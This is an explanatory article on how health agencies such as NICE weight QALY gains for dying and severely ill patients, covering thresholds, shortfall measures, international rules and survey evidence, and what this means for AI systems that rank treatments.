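# Whose value weights should an AI system use when it trades life against cost?

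## What is a value weight, and why does an AI system need one?

A value weight is a number that multiplies a health gain to show how much more or less it counts than the same gain to someone else. One extra year of life for a patient with a weight of 2 counts as much as two extra years for a patient with a weight of 1. Health agencies use these weights to decide which treatments a public health service should pay for, because the budget never covers everything that works, so they have to compare gains to different people.

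The best documented case is England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) must fund. From 2009 to 2022, NICE gave extra weight to extending the lives of people near death, and it has since replaced that with a weight for severe conditions. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that ranks treatments, or advises a doctor or an official on them, has to make the same comparison between patients, and it will apply some weight whether or not anybody chose one.

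### Measuring a health gain and its price

An agency needs a common unit to compare a drug that extends life with one that relieves pain. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people value the same. The quality part comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers ask members of the public how good or bad it would be to live in the health states that different combinations of answers describe. They use the replies to place each state on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. In NICE's example, five years make 5 QALYs in a state worth 1 and 2.5 QALYs in a state worth 0.5.

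A treatment's cost per QALY is its extra cost compared with current care, divided by the extra QALYs it provides. Suppose a drug costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year. It provides half a QALY more, so its cost per QALY is £20,000.

### The threshold, and what the money would have bought

The threshold is the highest cost per QALY that an agency normally accepts. Since April 2026 NICE has used a range of £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000, with no sharp cut-off. Under NICE's manual (2026), a committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate if a treatment costs less than £25,000 per QALY. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must also discuss how certain the estimate is, what benefits the QALY doesn't capture and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the committee needs an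 increasingly strong case for recommending the treatment as the cost per QALY rises.

A threshold makes sense because of opportunity cost, which is the health lost elsewhere when money is spent on this treatment. The NHS has a fixed budget and a legal duty to fund what NICE recommends, so the money for a new drug comes out of other care. According to the manual, the right maximum is the opportunity cost of that displaced care, but NICE lacks the information to calculate it precisely, so it uses a range.

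Martin, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different types of NHS expenditure on health*, tried to estimate the figure from NHS records by comparing spending and deaths before the age of 75 across 151 local areas of England. The NHS sends more money to sicker areas, so a plain comparison would misleadingly link high spending to high mortality. To correct for this, they used features of the funding formulas, such as the gap between an area's actual budget and its target, which shift spending for reasons that they argue have no direct link to mortality after adjusting for local need. They then converted the effect on deaths into QALYs. One more QALY cost the NHS between £5,375 and £5,767 in 2016/17 when they treated all spending as one sum, and between £6,098 and £8,039 when they estimated separate effects for local services, specialised services and primary care.

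The conversion into QALYs is the least certain step. Almost half of NHS spending goes on diseases that kill few people, so the economists had to assume that the effect on deaths is a fair guide to the effect on quality of life, and their confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty. *Methods for the estimation of the … cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier and higher estimate, based on 2008 spending data, of £12,936 per QALY, with a probability of 0.89 that the true value is below £20,000.

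The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) uses £15,000 as its benchmark when it assesses the effects of its own policies. The drug companies' trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), objects that this figure is in 2016 prices, and its *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* adjusts it for inflation to £19,085. This adjustment assumes that the NHS still gives up the same mix of care for the same sort of patients when money runs short. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) doubt that it does in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with NICE's range, because even £19,085 is well below £25,000. A better reason for caution is that the two studies share authors and much of their method, so their agreement is weaker support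 than it looks.

The range went up in 2026, even though it was already above the estimated opportunity cost. The government announced the rise on 1 December 2025 as part of a deal with the United States on medicines, and NICE (2025) described the aim as a better operating environment for drug companies. Ministers then gave themselves the power to set the threshold. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), its response to the consultation, DHSC argued that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it gives no reason to think that displaced care has become less productive, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues point out that the government offered no evidence of this. The old range wasn't based on evidence about displaced care either, as it came out of deliberation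 in NICE's early years.

The new range applies to NICE's technology appraisals, the reviews that lead to a funding duty, and does not reopen past rejections. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year as a result. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports that the ABPI had estimated the benefit by November. That estimate covers the patients who gain, but not those who lose out when the NHS spends less on other care. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, cite a calculation that the new medicines NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 brought 3.75 million healthy life years, and that the same money would have brought five million if the NHS had spent it on other care.

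### Putting a weight into the rule

Write C for the extra cost of a treatment, Q for the extra QALYs, k for the threshold and w for the value weight. The agency funds the treatment if

C / (w × Q) ≤ k

Multiplying both sides by w gives C / Q ≤ w × k, so a weight of 1.7 has the same effect as a threshold 1.7 times as high. NICE now gives weights of 1.2 and 1.7 to severe conditions. *NICE's new methods* (Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell, 2022) calculates that under the old threshold range, these weights raised the upper limit from £30,000 to £36,000 and £51,000. Under the new range, they raise it from £35,000 to £42,000 and £59,500.

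A hypothetical drug costs £12,000 more than current care and adds 0.25 QALY, so its cost per QALY is £48,000. With w = 1, this is above the range and the drug fails. With w = 1.7, the committee counts the gain as 0.425 QALY, which lowers the weighted cost per QALY to about £28,200 and brings the drug inside the range.

The drug passes only narrowly, though, and the result depends on which threshold in the range the committee uses. NICE asks for the net health benefit, w × Q − C / k, which shows this. Without the weight, the drug scores −0.23 QALY at a threshold of £25,000 and −0.09 at £35,000. With the weight, it scores −0.055 and +0.08, so the weight turns a loss into a gain at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

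These calculations still assume that NICE's threshold is the cost of gaining one QALY for other patients. If that cost is £15,000, the £12,000 would have bought other patients 0.8 of a QALY, compared with the 0.25 QALY gained from the drug. The next table repeats the calculation with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Cost of one more QALY in the NHS | QALYs lost elsewhere for £12,000 |
|---|---|---|
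| Martin and colleagues | £5,375 to £8,039 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Claxton and colleagues | £12,936 | 0.93 |
| DHSC benchmark | £15,000 | 0.80 |
| ABPI's uplift of the benchmark | £19,085 | 0.63 |

In every row, the loss is larger than the 0.25 gained, even after weighting raises that gain to 0.425. At £15,000 per QALY, the weight would have to be 3.2 for the gain to equal the loss. Some people may well think these patients deserve that weight, but a person who supports a weight of 1.7 and accepts the DHSC benchmark should reject this drug, even though it could be approved under NICE's rule.

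Charlton and colleagues also object that NICE gives extra weight to the gains of patients who get a new drug, but not to the losses of patients whose care is cut to fund it. Some of the patients who lose care may be just as ill. If all of them were, the same weight would apply to both sides and cancel out. A consistent rule would compare the weighted gain with the weighted loss, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly which services the NHS cuts to fund a given drug, or which patients lose them.

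### Two measures of how much a condition takes away

Giving some patients a weight above 1 requires a rule for who gets it. NICE's 2009 rule was based on how long patients had left to live. Its current rule depends on how much future health the condition takes away, which can be calculated in two ways.

Absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs a person loses because of a condition. It equals E − R, where E is the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect in the general population, and R is the QALYs that patients can expect with current treatment. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of E, or (E − R) / E. NICE discounts both, so a QALY decades away counts for less than one this year.

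The figures below are invented and rounded, but they fit published values for other ages. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2025) puts expected discounted QALYs at about 12 at age 62, and its figures imply more than 24.5 at age 5. Two people have a condition that leaves each of them 1 QALY.

| | 30-year-old | 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|
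| Expected QALYs without the condition | 21 | 8 |
| Expected QALYs with the condition | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute shortfall | 20 | 7 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The younger person is nearly three times as badly off by the absolute measure, but the two are close by the proportional measure. If the condition instead took half of each person's future health, the absolute shortfalls would be 10.5 and 4, while the proportional shortfall would be 0.5 for both.

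The reason is that nobody can lose more QALYs than they had to look forward to, and older people have fewer. From about the age of 62, patients cannot have an absolute shortfall of 12, the lowest that earns extra weight from NICE today, except in a few theoretical cases. Wailoo and colleagues found the same pattern in NICE's records from before 2022, where every decision with an absolute shortfall above 18 concerned patients who started treatment before the age of 20. The 30-year-old in the table is therefore an extreme case. Average proportional shortfall, by contrast, stayed around 0.55 for patients under 40 and peaked soon after 60.

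An agency that picks one of these measures takes a position on age, even if its rule doesn't refer to age. Absolute shortfall counts a lost QALY the same whoever loses it, while proportional shortfall counts losing all of one's remaining QALYs as equally bad at 30 and at 75. NICE calculates both and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

### Why a ranking always contains a weight

Suppose an AI system advises a hospital that can spend £12,000 on one of two patients. The money would bring 0.25 QALY to a dying patient or 0.4 QALY to a patient with a long-term illness. If the system puts the dying patient first on grounds of benefit and cost, it has counted that patient's QALYs at least 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 times as heavily as the other's. If it puts the other patient first, it has used a relative weight of 1.6 or less, and a tie means exactly 1.6. Any ranking therefore implies a limit on the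 weight or an exact value, even if nobody entered a number into the system. If a change of wording reverses the ranking, the system's weight is unstable, which is little better than a bad one.

There are some ways to avoid this, each with a drawback. The system can present an unranked list of costs and benefits and leave the choice to a doctor, who then supplies the weight. It can follow a fixed rule such as "the dying always come first", which amounts to an unlimited weight. Or it can draw lots, but then it ignores the benefits and costs it was meant to compare.

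In the standard method of NICE's manual, every QALY has the same weight, and a committee needs moral reasons and evidence to depart from that. But weighting QALYs equally is different from weighting people equally. With the figures above, a treatment that saves the 30-year-old and restores full expected health adds 21 QALYs, and one that saves the 75-year-old adds 8, so at w = 1 the younger life counts 2.6 times as much. Someone who holds that every life saved counts the same would have to give the older patient's QALYs a weight of about 2.6. Disability raises the same difficulty, because a patient who will live on in a state worth 0.5 gains half as many QALYs per year saved as one who returns to full health. There is a good argument for w = 1, which is that it produces the most total health for the money, but a designer who accepts that argument is making a value judgment, not choosing a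 neutral setting.

### Explicit and implicit weights

An explicit weight is a number that somebody has written down as a weight, like NICE's 1.7, so people can look it up and object to it. An implicit weight follows from some other choice, and people have to calculate it from the results.

NICE uses both kinds of weight. For a small group of treatments for very rare diseases, it accepts £100,000 per QALY, about 3 to 4 times the ordinary range. Its manual adds no severity weight for these treatments because NICE considers severity already implicit in how it selects them. Most of the extra value therefore comes from the selection and the higher limit, with no stated weight for severity or rarity. Very large health gains can receive an explicit weight of up to 3 on top of the higher limit. NICE also uses a different method to value the future costs and benefits of some treatments that can cure,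 and it says the NHS then pays prices about 10% higher on average, which works like a weight of roughly 1.1.

The threshold implies a value weight. If £15,000 buys one QALY elsewhere in the NHS and NICE will pay £25,000 to £35,000 for one from a new drug, then a QALY for patients who get the drug counts about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much as a QALY for patients who lose care. Under the old range, it counted 1.3 to 2 times as much. The 2026 increase therefore raised this weight, though the government justified it by citing investment and access to medicines.

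Even scoring health states involves some weighting. In 2026 NICE adopted new scores for the EQ-5D. Cross and colleagues expect them to make new medicines look more beneficial than before for the same actual effect, while Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the industry that they could restrict access to medicines that improve life without lengthening it. Both could be right. Suppose the score for a poor state of health rises from 0.3 to 0.5. An extra year in that state now adds 0.5 QALY instead of 0.3, while a year in full health instead of that state adds 0.5 instead of 0.7. The new score gives survival more weight relative to quality of life without anyone having to decide that it should.

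Weights that an AI system learns from data are implicit. Suppose developers trained a model to predict the decisions NICE made when life-extending drugs for dying patients could pass at £50,000 per QALY and most others had to stay under £30,000. To predict well, the model would have to treat a QALY near death as worth about 1.7 ordinary ones. It would keep doing so after NICE dropped that rule in 2022, unless somebody noticed and retrained it. Deleting the column that marks patients as near the end of life might not help much, since a diagnosis of advanced cancer carries most of the same information. Finding such a weight requires giving the system many pairs of cases and inferring the weight from its choices.

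## How did health agencies write extra weight for the dying and the severely ill into their rules?

NICE's allowance of £50,000 per QALY for dying patients' drugs grew out of a dispute over four treatments for advanced kidney cancer. In 2008 NICE provisionally refused all four, which caused a public outcry. *Metastatic renal cell cancer treatments*, a review of the trials that appeared during the dispute, found that the drugs clearly helped patients. It lists NICE's estimates of their cost per QALY: £71,462 for sunitinib, £94,385 for temsirolimus, £102,498 for sorafenib and £171,301 for bevacizumab. Even sunitinib cost more than twice the £30,000 that was then the top of NICE's normal range.

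### The Richards review

The outcry added to a wider dispute about private payment. Patients who bought drugs that the NHS wouldn't fund risked losing free NHS care for the same illness. The official guidance was unclear, and hospitals interpreted it differently. In June 2008 the Secretary of State for Health asked Mike Richards, the government's clinical director for cancer, to review the policy. According to the UK government, he spoke to more than 2,000 patients, members of the public, NHS staff and others.

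Richards (2008), in *Improving access to medicines for NHS patients*, concluded that patients who bought an extra drug should keep their NHS care, as long as they received the drug separately. He rejected "top-ups", under which the NHS would supply the drug itself and charge for it. He argued that this would be unfair to patients who couldn't pay, and that the NHS would be selling treatments it had judged poor value. He printed a letter from a patient with advanced cancer who had supported top-ups on a questionnaire but later feared that families of moderate means would come under pressure to find the money just as they were losing someone.

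Richards therefore wanted more drugs funded, so that as few patients as possible would face the choice. In his fifth recommendation, he asked the Department of Health to work with NICE on affordable ways to provide drugs near the end of life that failed the normal test, and to press drug companies for more flexible prices. He mentioned a more flexible threshold for less common conditions as one option. The government accepted his recommendations on 4 November 2008, the day it published them.

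Little data supported the recommendation. Richards cited a "common perception" that assessments of new drugs gave too little weight to the value society places on supporting people near death. A year later, Dixon, Longworth and Wailoo (2009), university researchers in NICE's own Decision Support Unit, wrote in *Assessing technologies at the end of life* that the recommendation wasn't based on scientific evidence, and that the review was highly selective in whom it consulted and how it asked for their views. Five of the 15 organisations that Richards thanked for arranging seminars, citizens' juries and focus groups were cancer charities. That is understandable, since cancer drugs largely prompted the review, but it's a weak basis for claims about what society as a whole values.

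### The reasons NICE gave

NICE consulted on draft advice for five weeks, and the final version took effect on 5 January 2009, two months after the Richards report. When NICE announced the draft, its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said that patients and the public "place considerable value" on treatments that may extend life close to death, and that NICE should reflect that view. He added that NICE wanted to help solve the problem of patients paying for drugs. NICE's chair, Michael Rawlins, said in a radio interview quoted in The Independent's *Nice eases cancer drug rationing* that the extra weeks and months "can be very special".

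The formal document, NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009), gives a longer list of reasons. NICE's committees had already approved some drugs above the normal cost-effectiveness range where they saw benefits that the standard method missed. NICE had also published principles on social value judgements and heard from its Citizens Council, a panel of the public that met in November 2008. It also cited the long-term benefits of innovation to the NHS, especially the need to support new drugs for small groups of patients with incurable illnesses.

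These grounds don't all support the same rule. If the extra months matter more because the patient is dying, the weight should apply to any treatment that provides them, whether the treatment is old or new and whether the disease is rare or common. A wish to reward innovation would also justify paying more for a new arthritis drug, regardless of how much a dying person's time is worth. By combining the two, NICE left it unclear what the extra weight was for, and so what evidence could show that it was too high or too low.

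Critics objected from the start. The economist Alan Maynard argued in Health Policy Insight that a more generous cut-off would favour patients who were near death or had rarer conditions over everyone else. He wanted NICE to tighten its cut-off instead, to a maximum of £20,000 per QALY.

### Who qualified

A committee considered the advice only if its most plausible estimate of a drug's cost per QALY was above £30,000. The drug then had to meet all the criteria.

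The first condition was that the patients had a short life expectancy, normally less than 24 months. Dixon and colleagues questioned whether this was the right measure. Much of the argument for extra time near death is that people need it to put their affairs in order, which suggests it matters most soon after an unexpected terminal diagnosis. But everyone eventually has less than two years to live, and some people have known for a long time that they were dying.

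The second criterion was enough evidence that the treatment extended life, normally by at least three months compared with current NHS treatment. The draft had asked only for a "substantial" extension. A treatment that relieved a dying patient's pain without lengthening life therefore earned no extra weight. Charlton (2019), in *NICE and Fair?*, points out that the rules also gave the same weight to a drug that added three months as to one that added five years.

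The third criterion, a small patient population, had the least to do with the value of the patients' time. The draft set a limit of 7,000 new patients a year. The final version gave no number but required committees to add up the patients for all of a drug's licensed uses, so that a company couldn't divide a common disease into many small ones. Cost seems to have been the main reason for keeping the group small. Rawlins told the BBC that extending the approach to all conditions would cost the NHS hundreds of millions of pounds.

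The draft and the version in force at the start of 2009 included a fourth condition, that the NHS have no other treatment of comparable benefit. The July 2009 revision omits it.

Committees also had to be satisfied that the estimate of extra survival was robust and that the assumptions in the economic model were plausible and objective. NICE intended to review each approval within about two years, and normally to ask for data on whether patients in ordinary care lived as much longer as expected. But these safeguards were in tension with the purpose of the rule. NICE told committees in its manual to be more cautious about uncertain estimates once a drug cost more than £20,000 per QALY, and Charlton notes that drugs considered under the end-of-life rules nearly always did. Many of them also relied on short trials or on trials with no comparison group. In 2016 NICE relaxed the rules further,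 requiring only the "prospect" of adding three months of life and dropping the small-population criterion.

Charlton studied 32 NICE policy documents from 1999 to 2018 and interviewed eight people who had long taken part in NICE's work or watched it closely. She concludes that NICE never offered an empirical or theoretical basis for any of the three criteria.

### The two calculations

For a drug that qualified, NICE asked the committee to consider what would happen if the added time counted at the full quality of life of a healthy person of the same age. NICE also asked it to consider how much extra weight the QALYs would need for the drug to come within the normal range.

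The first calculation can raise the value of added time only by a limited amount. If u is the patient's quality of life during that time and h is that of a healthy person of the same age, a year of added life counts as u QALYs in the standard method and h QALYs in this one, so its value is multiplied by h / u. For example, if a drug adds six months at a quality of 0.7 and a healthy person of that age has a quality of 0.85, the gain rises from 0.35 to 0.425 QALY, and a cost per QALY of £50,000 falls to about £41,200. Even if h were 1, the highest possible value, the cost per QALY would fall only to £35,000, which is still above the range.

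Raftery (2009), a health economist at Southampton University, reached a much larger figure for sunitinib in *End of life drugs*. In the manufacturer's model, patients' quality of life rose from 0.70 before treatment to 0.78 after it, a gain of 0.08. Raftery reasoned that using the largest possible gain, 0.30, could cut the cost per QALY by a factor of almost four. This estimate looks too high, because the advice changed the quality of the months that the drug added, and the standard method already counted a month at 0.78 as 0.78 of a healthy month, not as 0.08. The effect could have been that large only if most of the benefit came from better quality during time the patient would have had anyway.

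Oddly, the correction also grew as patients felt worse during the added months, because h / u rises as u falls. If h were 0.85, it would multiply the added time by 1.7 for a drug whose harsh side effects left patients at 0.5, compared with 1.2 for a drug that left them at 0.7. But the same feature gave a patient with a long-standing disability as much credit for an extra month as anyone else of the same age, which the standard method doesn't do.

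Dixon and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in which people valued ill health lasting for different lengths of time before death. People said either how much life they would give up to spend the rest in full health, or what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of full health. If time near death is especially precious, people should give up less of it when less remains. The results were mixed, and most samples had fewer than 100 people. Where short periods received higher values, the difference in quality score was typically less than 0.03. Raising a score from 0.70 to 0.73 makes the added time worth about 4% more, whereas a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY needs its benefit to count for 67% more to reach £30,000 per QALY.

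So committees had to rely mainly on the second calculation, which divides the drug's cost per QALY by the threshold to give the weight required. They first used the advice in February 2009, on the kidney cancer drugs. The next table shows the weights implied by the costs that Raftery reports.

| Drug | Cost per QALY | Weight needed to reach £30,000 | Weight needed to reach £20,000 | Result in February 2009 |
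|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | about £50,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Recommended |
| Sorafenib | £66,000 | 2.2 | 3.3 | Refused in draft |
| Temsirolimus | £102,000 | 3.4 | 5.1 | Refused in draft |

Bevacizumab was excluded before the calculation because it was licensed for cancers of the lung, breast, colon and rectum as well as the kidney, which made its total number of patients too large.

The estimate for sunitinib had fallen since 2008 because the committee had newer trial results. According to Raftery, the price had not changed since the earlier refusal. The committee accepted that about 4,000 patients could have the drug, that they would otherwise live for less than two years and that it would add more than three months. It admitted that the weight needed "might be at the upper end of any plausible range", but regarded sunitinib as a real advance in a disease with few treatments. For the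 other two drugs, it said the weight would be "much too great". Nobody had published a plausible range beforehand, so companies and patients could learn its upper limit only from the decisions.

Under the advice, the committee also worked backwards from the company's price. It calculated the weight the drug would need to pass, then asked whether it could accept that weight. It could instead have chosen a weight it believed dying patients deserved, such as 1.5, and applied it to every drug to see which ones passed. Once companies know roughly how high a weight a committee will accept, they have good reason to set their prices to match.

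### How a judgement became a limit of £50,000

At first it wasn't clear that the advice would change much. HealthDay's *New UK Guidelines on Cancer Drugs May Not Improve Access* reports a January 2009 analysis in which Raftery concluded that the new criteria would not make available 11 end-of-life drugs that NICE had refused between 1999 and 2008. A month later, after the kidney cancer decisions, Raftery (2009), in the second part of *End of life drugs*, estimated that the premium needed to bring sunitinib down to £25,000, the middle of the range, was about 2. He also warned against concluding that a new threshold lay between £50,000 and £66,000, because the decisions had depended partly on how each model scored quality of life.

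A new threshold nevertheless emerged. *Extending life for people with a terminal illness* cites Longson and Littlejohns's review of the early decisions, which found that NICE's committees had recommended drugs at costs that implied a weight of 1.7. This is consistent with Raftery's figure of 2, because £50,000 per QALY is about 1.7 times £30,000 and twice £25,000. *Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* says that the £50,000 threshold "has emerged over time", and by 2019 Charlton described it as a precise maximum. Up to then, only cancer drugs had benefited from it.

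Charlton's interviews help to explain why the £50,000 limit lasted. If a committee refused a cancer drug that cost less than £50,000 per QALY, after earlier committees had accepted others at that price, it would face protests and perhaps an appeal or a court case. One interviewee said that the rules left committee members less room for judgement and turned appraisal into a "rubber stamping exercise". The limit also applied to the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate pot of money in England. From 2016 a committee could send a promising but unproven cancer drug to the fund if the drug had a plausible chance of meeting the normal criteria, which for these drugs meant costing no more than £50,000 per QALY.

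NICE's officials described the change inconsistently. Rawlins said that the advice would have the effect of "extending the threshold range", but the written advice left the range unchanged and referred to giving greater weight to QALYs. Both approaches have the same effect for a single drug, but they need different justifications. Dixon and colleagues point out that the threshold is meant to reflect opportunity cost. That cost is the same whether the money goes to a dying patient or to someone else, so any reason for the higher limit must be about the benefit. Either QALYs fail to measure how much dying patients themselves value the extra time, or the public wants those patients to have priority even when the measurement is right. Better questionnaires could settle the first claim but not the second, which is about fairness.

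The weight of 1.7 began as a by-product of what drug companies charged, and nobody deliberately chose it. Ministers asked for more drugs to be available near the end of life, Richards passed on what he took to be a common feeling, and NICE wrote criteria without a number. A committee then accepted one drug at about £50,000, and later committees treated that price as a limit. By the end, the weight was explicit in the sense that everyone knew the figure.

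The two-year limit also treated similar patients very differently. Suppose two cancer drugs each cost £45,000 per QALY and add four months of life. The one for patients who would otherwise live for 20 months could pass, while the one for patients who would otherwise live for 30 months would normally fail. Probably nobody's view of the value of life changes that abruptly at two years. The word "normally" gave committees some discretion near the limit, but the extra weight still didn't decrease gradually as life expectancy rose.

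### What the premium cost other patients

Collins and Latimer (2013), in *NICE's end of life decision making scheme*, estimated how the scheme affected the health of the population. *NICE's new methods* gives their results for drugs that NICE recommended under the scheme between 2009 and 2011. Those drugs brought patients with late-stage cancer an estimated 12,401 QALYs a year. To pay for them, the NHS gave up care that would have brought other patients an estimated 18,330 to 27,496 QALYs a year, so the net loss was about 5,900 to 15,100 a year.

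Dividing a bill of about £550 million a year by £30,000 gives the lower estimate of QALYs lost, and dividing it by £20,000 gives the higher one. The estimate therefore assumes that gaining a QALY elsewhere in the NHS costs between £20,000 and £30,000, which is NICE's own threshold range. Each QALY that the cancer patients gained cost about £44,300.

The scheme was designed to accept fewer QALYs in return for giving them to people near death, so a net loss of QALYs doesn't by itself show that it failed. The fairer test is whether the gain exceeds the loss after weighting. At a weight of 1.7, the 12,401 QALYs gained count as about 21,100, which is more than the smaller estimate of the loss but well below the larger one. The scheme passes this test only if a QALY elsewhere cost the NHS more than about £26,000.

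Later research makes that unlikely. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists an estimate of £18,317 per QALY alongside the £12,936 of Claxton and colleagues. At these figures, £550 million corresponds to a loss of about 30,000 or 42,500 QALYs a year, and the cancer patients' QALYs would need a weight of 2.4 or 3.4 to make up for it. The University of York, where some of that research took place, gives the example of a new drug that costs £30,000 per QALY, the ordinary limit. If the drug adds £10 million a year to NHS costs, the patients who receive it gain 333 QALYs and other patients lose 773. At £50,000 per QALY, the same money would bring a gain of only 200 QALYs, and other patients would still lose 773.

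The drug industry disputed the study. Catchpole (2013), in *Analysis of the impact of extending end of life treatments*, wrote for the ABPI that the study usefully showed how the threshold should work in principle, but relied on several "highly simplistic" assumptions. The one he singled out was Collins and Latimer's reading of two British surveys as evidence against extra weight near death. In one of those surveys, he objected, more people had favoured the patients with less time left than had favoured the others. If he was right, the public may have been more willing to accept the loss than Collins and Latimer suggested, though the loss would be just as large.

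The premium had a further cost that the totals don't include. Without it, some companies would have stopped offering their drugs to the NHS, but others might have cut their prices to get under £30,000. Where a company would have cut its price, dying patients would have had the same treatment without the premium, so the premium only moved money from other patients' care to the manufacturer.

### Scales of severity in the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden

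Other European countries gave extra weight to severe illness in general and counted nearness to death as one form of severity. Their rules don't use NICE's 24-month cutoff, but each country has had to decide how to measure severity and how much extra to pay for treating it.

The Dutch National Health Care Institute advises the government on which treatments the compulsory basic insurance should cover. In 2015 it linked its maximum cost per QALY to proportional shortfall, the share of expected future health that a condition takes away. The maximum was €20,000 for a share of 0.1 to 0.4, €50,000 for 0.41 to 0.7 and €80,000 above that. These limits give a QALY in the middle band 2.5 times the weight of one in the lowest band, and a QALY in the top band 4 times the weight. The 30-year-old and the 75-year-old in the earlier example would both be in the top band.

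An official advisory council on health care proposed the €80,000 figure in 2006. It was an expert judgement of what a rich country should be willing to pay, and the lower figures were also judgements. No survey had found that the Dutch public valued health gains in the top band exactly four times as highly as gains in the bottom band.

Norway publicly debated how to measure severity before choosing a method. In 2014, a national commission proposed giving priority according to how much health a person loses over a whole lifetime, but critics called this unfair to older people. The government then appointed a working group under the health economist Jon Magnussen, which in 2015 recommended absolute shortfall, the number of future QALYs lost. In 2016, Parliament backed severity as one of three criteria for priority, along with a treatment's benefit and the resources it uses.

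The Magnussen group suggested a scale with six classes of severity, with weights rising from 1 for a loss of fewer than 4 QALYs to 3 for a loss of 20 or more. It applied these weights to NOK 275,000, the cost of gaining one QALY elsewhere in the Norwegian health service, which it adapted from English research by Claxton and colleagues. The highest acceptable cost per QALY would therefore be NOK 825,000. In the earlier example, the 30-year-old, who loses 20 QALYs, would get a weight of 3, and the 75-year-old, who loses 7, would get 1.4. Norway doesn't discount future health when it measures severity, so the losses would be larger there, but the gap between young and old would remain. The politicians adopted the severity measure but didn't turn the group's weights into a binding table, so the people who decide on each treatment have to judge how much extra cost a severe condition justifies.

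The Norwegian design is more transparent than NICE's. It adds the severity weight to an estimate of what other patients lose, so anyone can see how much health the country would give up to prioritize severely ill patients. NICE applied its premium to a range that was already above most estimates of the cost of displaced care.

Sweden left more to judgement. In 1997 its parliament adopted three ranked principles for health care, with equal human dignity first, need and solidarity second, and cost-effectiveness third. TLV, the agency that decides which prescription drugs to subsidise, accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions, but it has no published formula for turning severity into a weight. In each case, its board considers the symptoms, the risk of death and the effect on the patient's life.

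The Swedish approach avoids excluding an unusual patient group because of a cutoff set without that group in mind. But it leaves the weights implicit, as NICE's 2009 advice did. Parliament gave the approach a democratic basis that NICE's premium lacked, but only for the principle that need comes before cost-effectiveness. It did not decide whether a severe condition should count one and a half times as much as a mild one or five times as much.

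### The United States: a floor in place of a premium

American law tries to stop the dying and the severely ill from being given less weight, rather than giving them extra weight. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up an institute to fund research comparing treatments, and barred it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide which care to recommend. The act also bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. Medicare may not use research comparing treatments in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending the life of someone who is younger, not disabled or not terminally ill. In 2022 Congress put a similar ban into the Inflation Reduction Act, which lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs.

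These provisions set a minimum but no maximum. A weight of 1.7 for dying patients would not break the rule on terminal illness, which only forbids valuing their lives less. Absolute shortfall would be much harder to defend, because it gives older people lower weights almost by definition. Even the standard QALY, with every weight at 1, is a problem under these provisions, because it gives less credit for extending a disabled person's life. Congress chose them on grounds of equal treatment, and it would make little sense to ask for a survey to support them, because a ban on discrimination is meant to hold even when most people would prefer to discriminate.

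The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review is a private non-profit in Boston whose reports influence American insurers. It can't set prices and isn't bound by the rules for Medicare. But disability groups had made the same complaint about its use of QALYs, and in 2018 it began to publish a second measure alongside them, the equal value of life-years gained. This measure counts every year that a treatment adds to life as 0.851, roughly the average quality of life in the American population, whatever the patient's own health. It counts improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway just as a QALY does.

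A treatment that gives one more year to someone whose quality of life is rated 0.5 therefore scores 0.851 instead of 0.5, as if that year had a value weight of 1.7. The method is close to the first calculation in NICE's 2009 advice, except that it uses one figure for all ages and applies whether or not the patient is dying. It shares that calculation's drawback: a drug that adds a year in severe pain gets the same credit for the added time as one that adds a year in comfort, even if every patient would choose the second. Partly for this reason, the Institute reports both measures, and a large gap between them shows that the result depends on how one values life with a disability or an illness. The 0.851 figure comes from data on the health of ordinary Americans, but applying it to everyone was a moral choice that the Institute made in response to its critics.

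## What do surveys show about public support for extra weight near death?

NICE had little evidence in 2009 that the public wanted extra weight for dying patients. Researchers have since tested the idea, mostly with stated preference surveys, which infer values from hypothetical choices. Unlike ordinary opinion polls, these surveys let people favour one patient only by taking treatment or money away from another. The results lean against extra weight for nearness to death alone, though not overwhelmingly.

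### How choices become a weight

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between patients who differ in several ways at once. For example, patient A will live for one year without treatment and patient B for five years. Treatment would add six months for A and nine months for B. The health service can treat only one of them, and respondents say which one it should treat.

A single answer says little, but thousands of answers about different pairs allow researchers to estimate a score for each feature. Write b for the score of one added year in full health, e for the extra score a patient gets for being near death, and G for the years that the treatment adds. A patient's total score V is b × G, plus e if the patient is near death. The usual model assumes that people choose A over B with probability

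exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

A dying patient's gain of G years then counts as much as a gain of G + e / b years for someone else, so the value weight is

w = 1 + e / (b × G)

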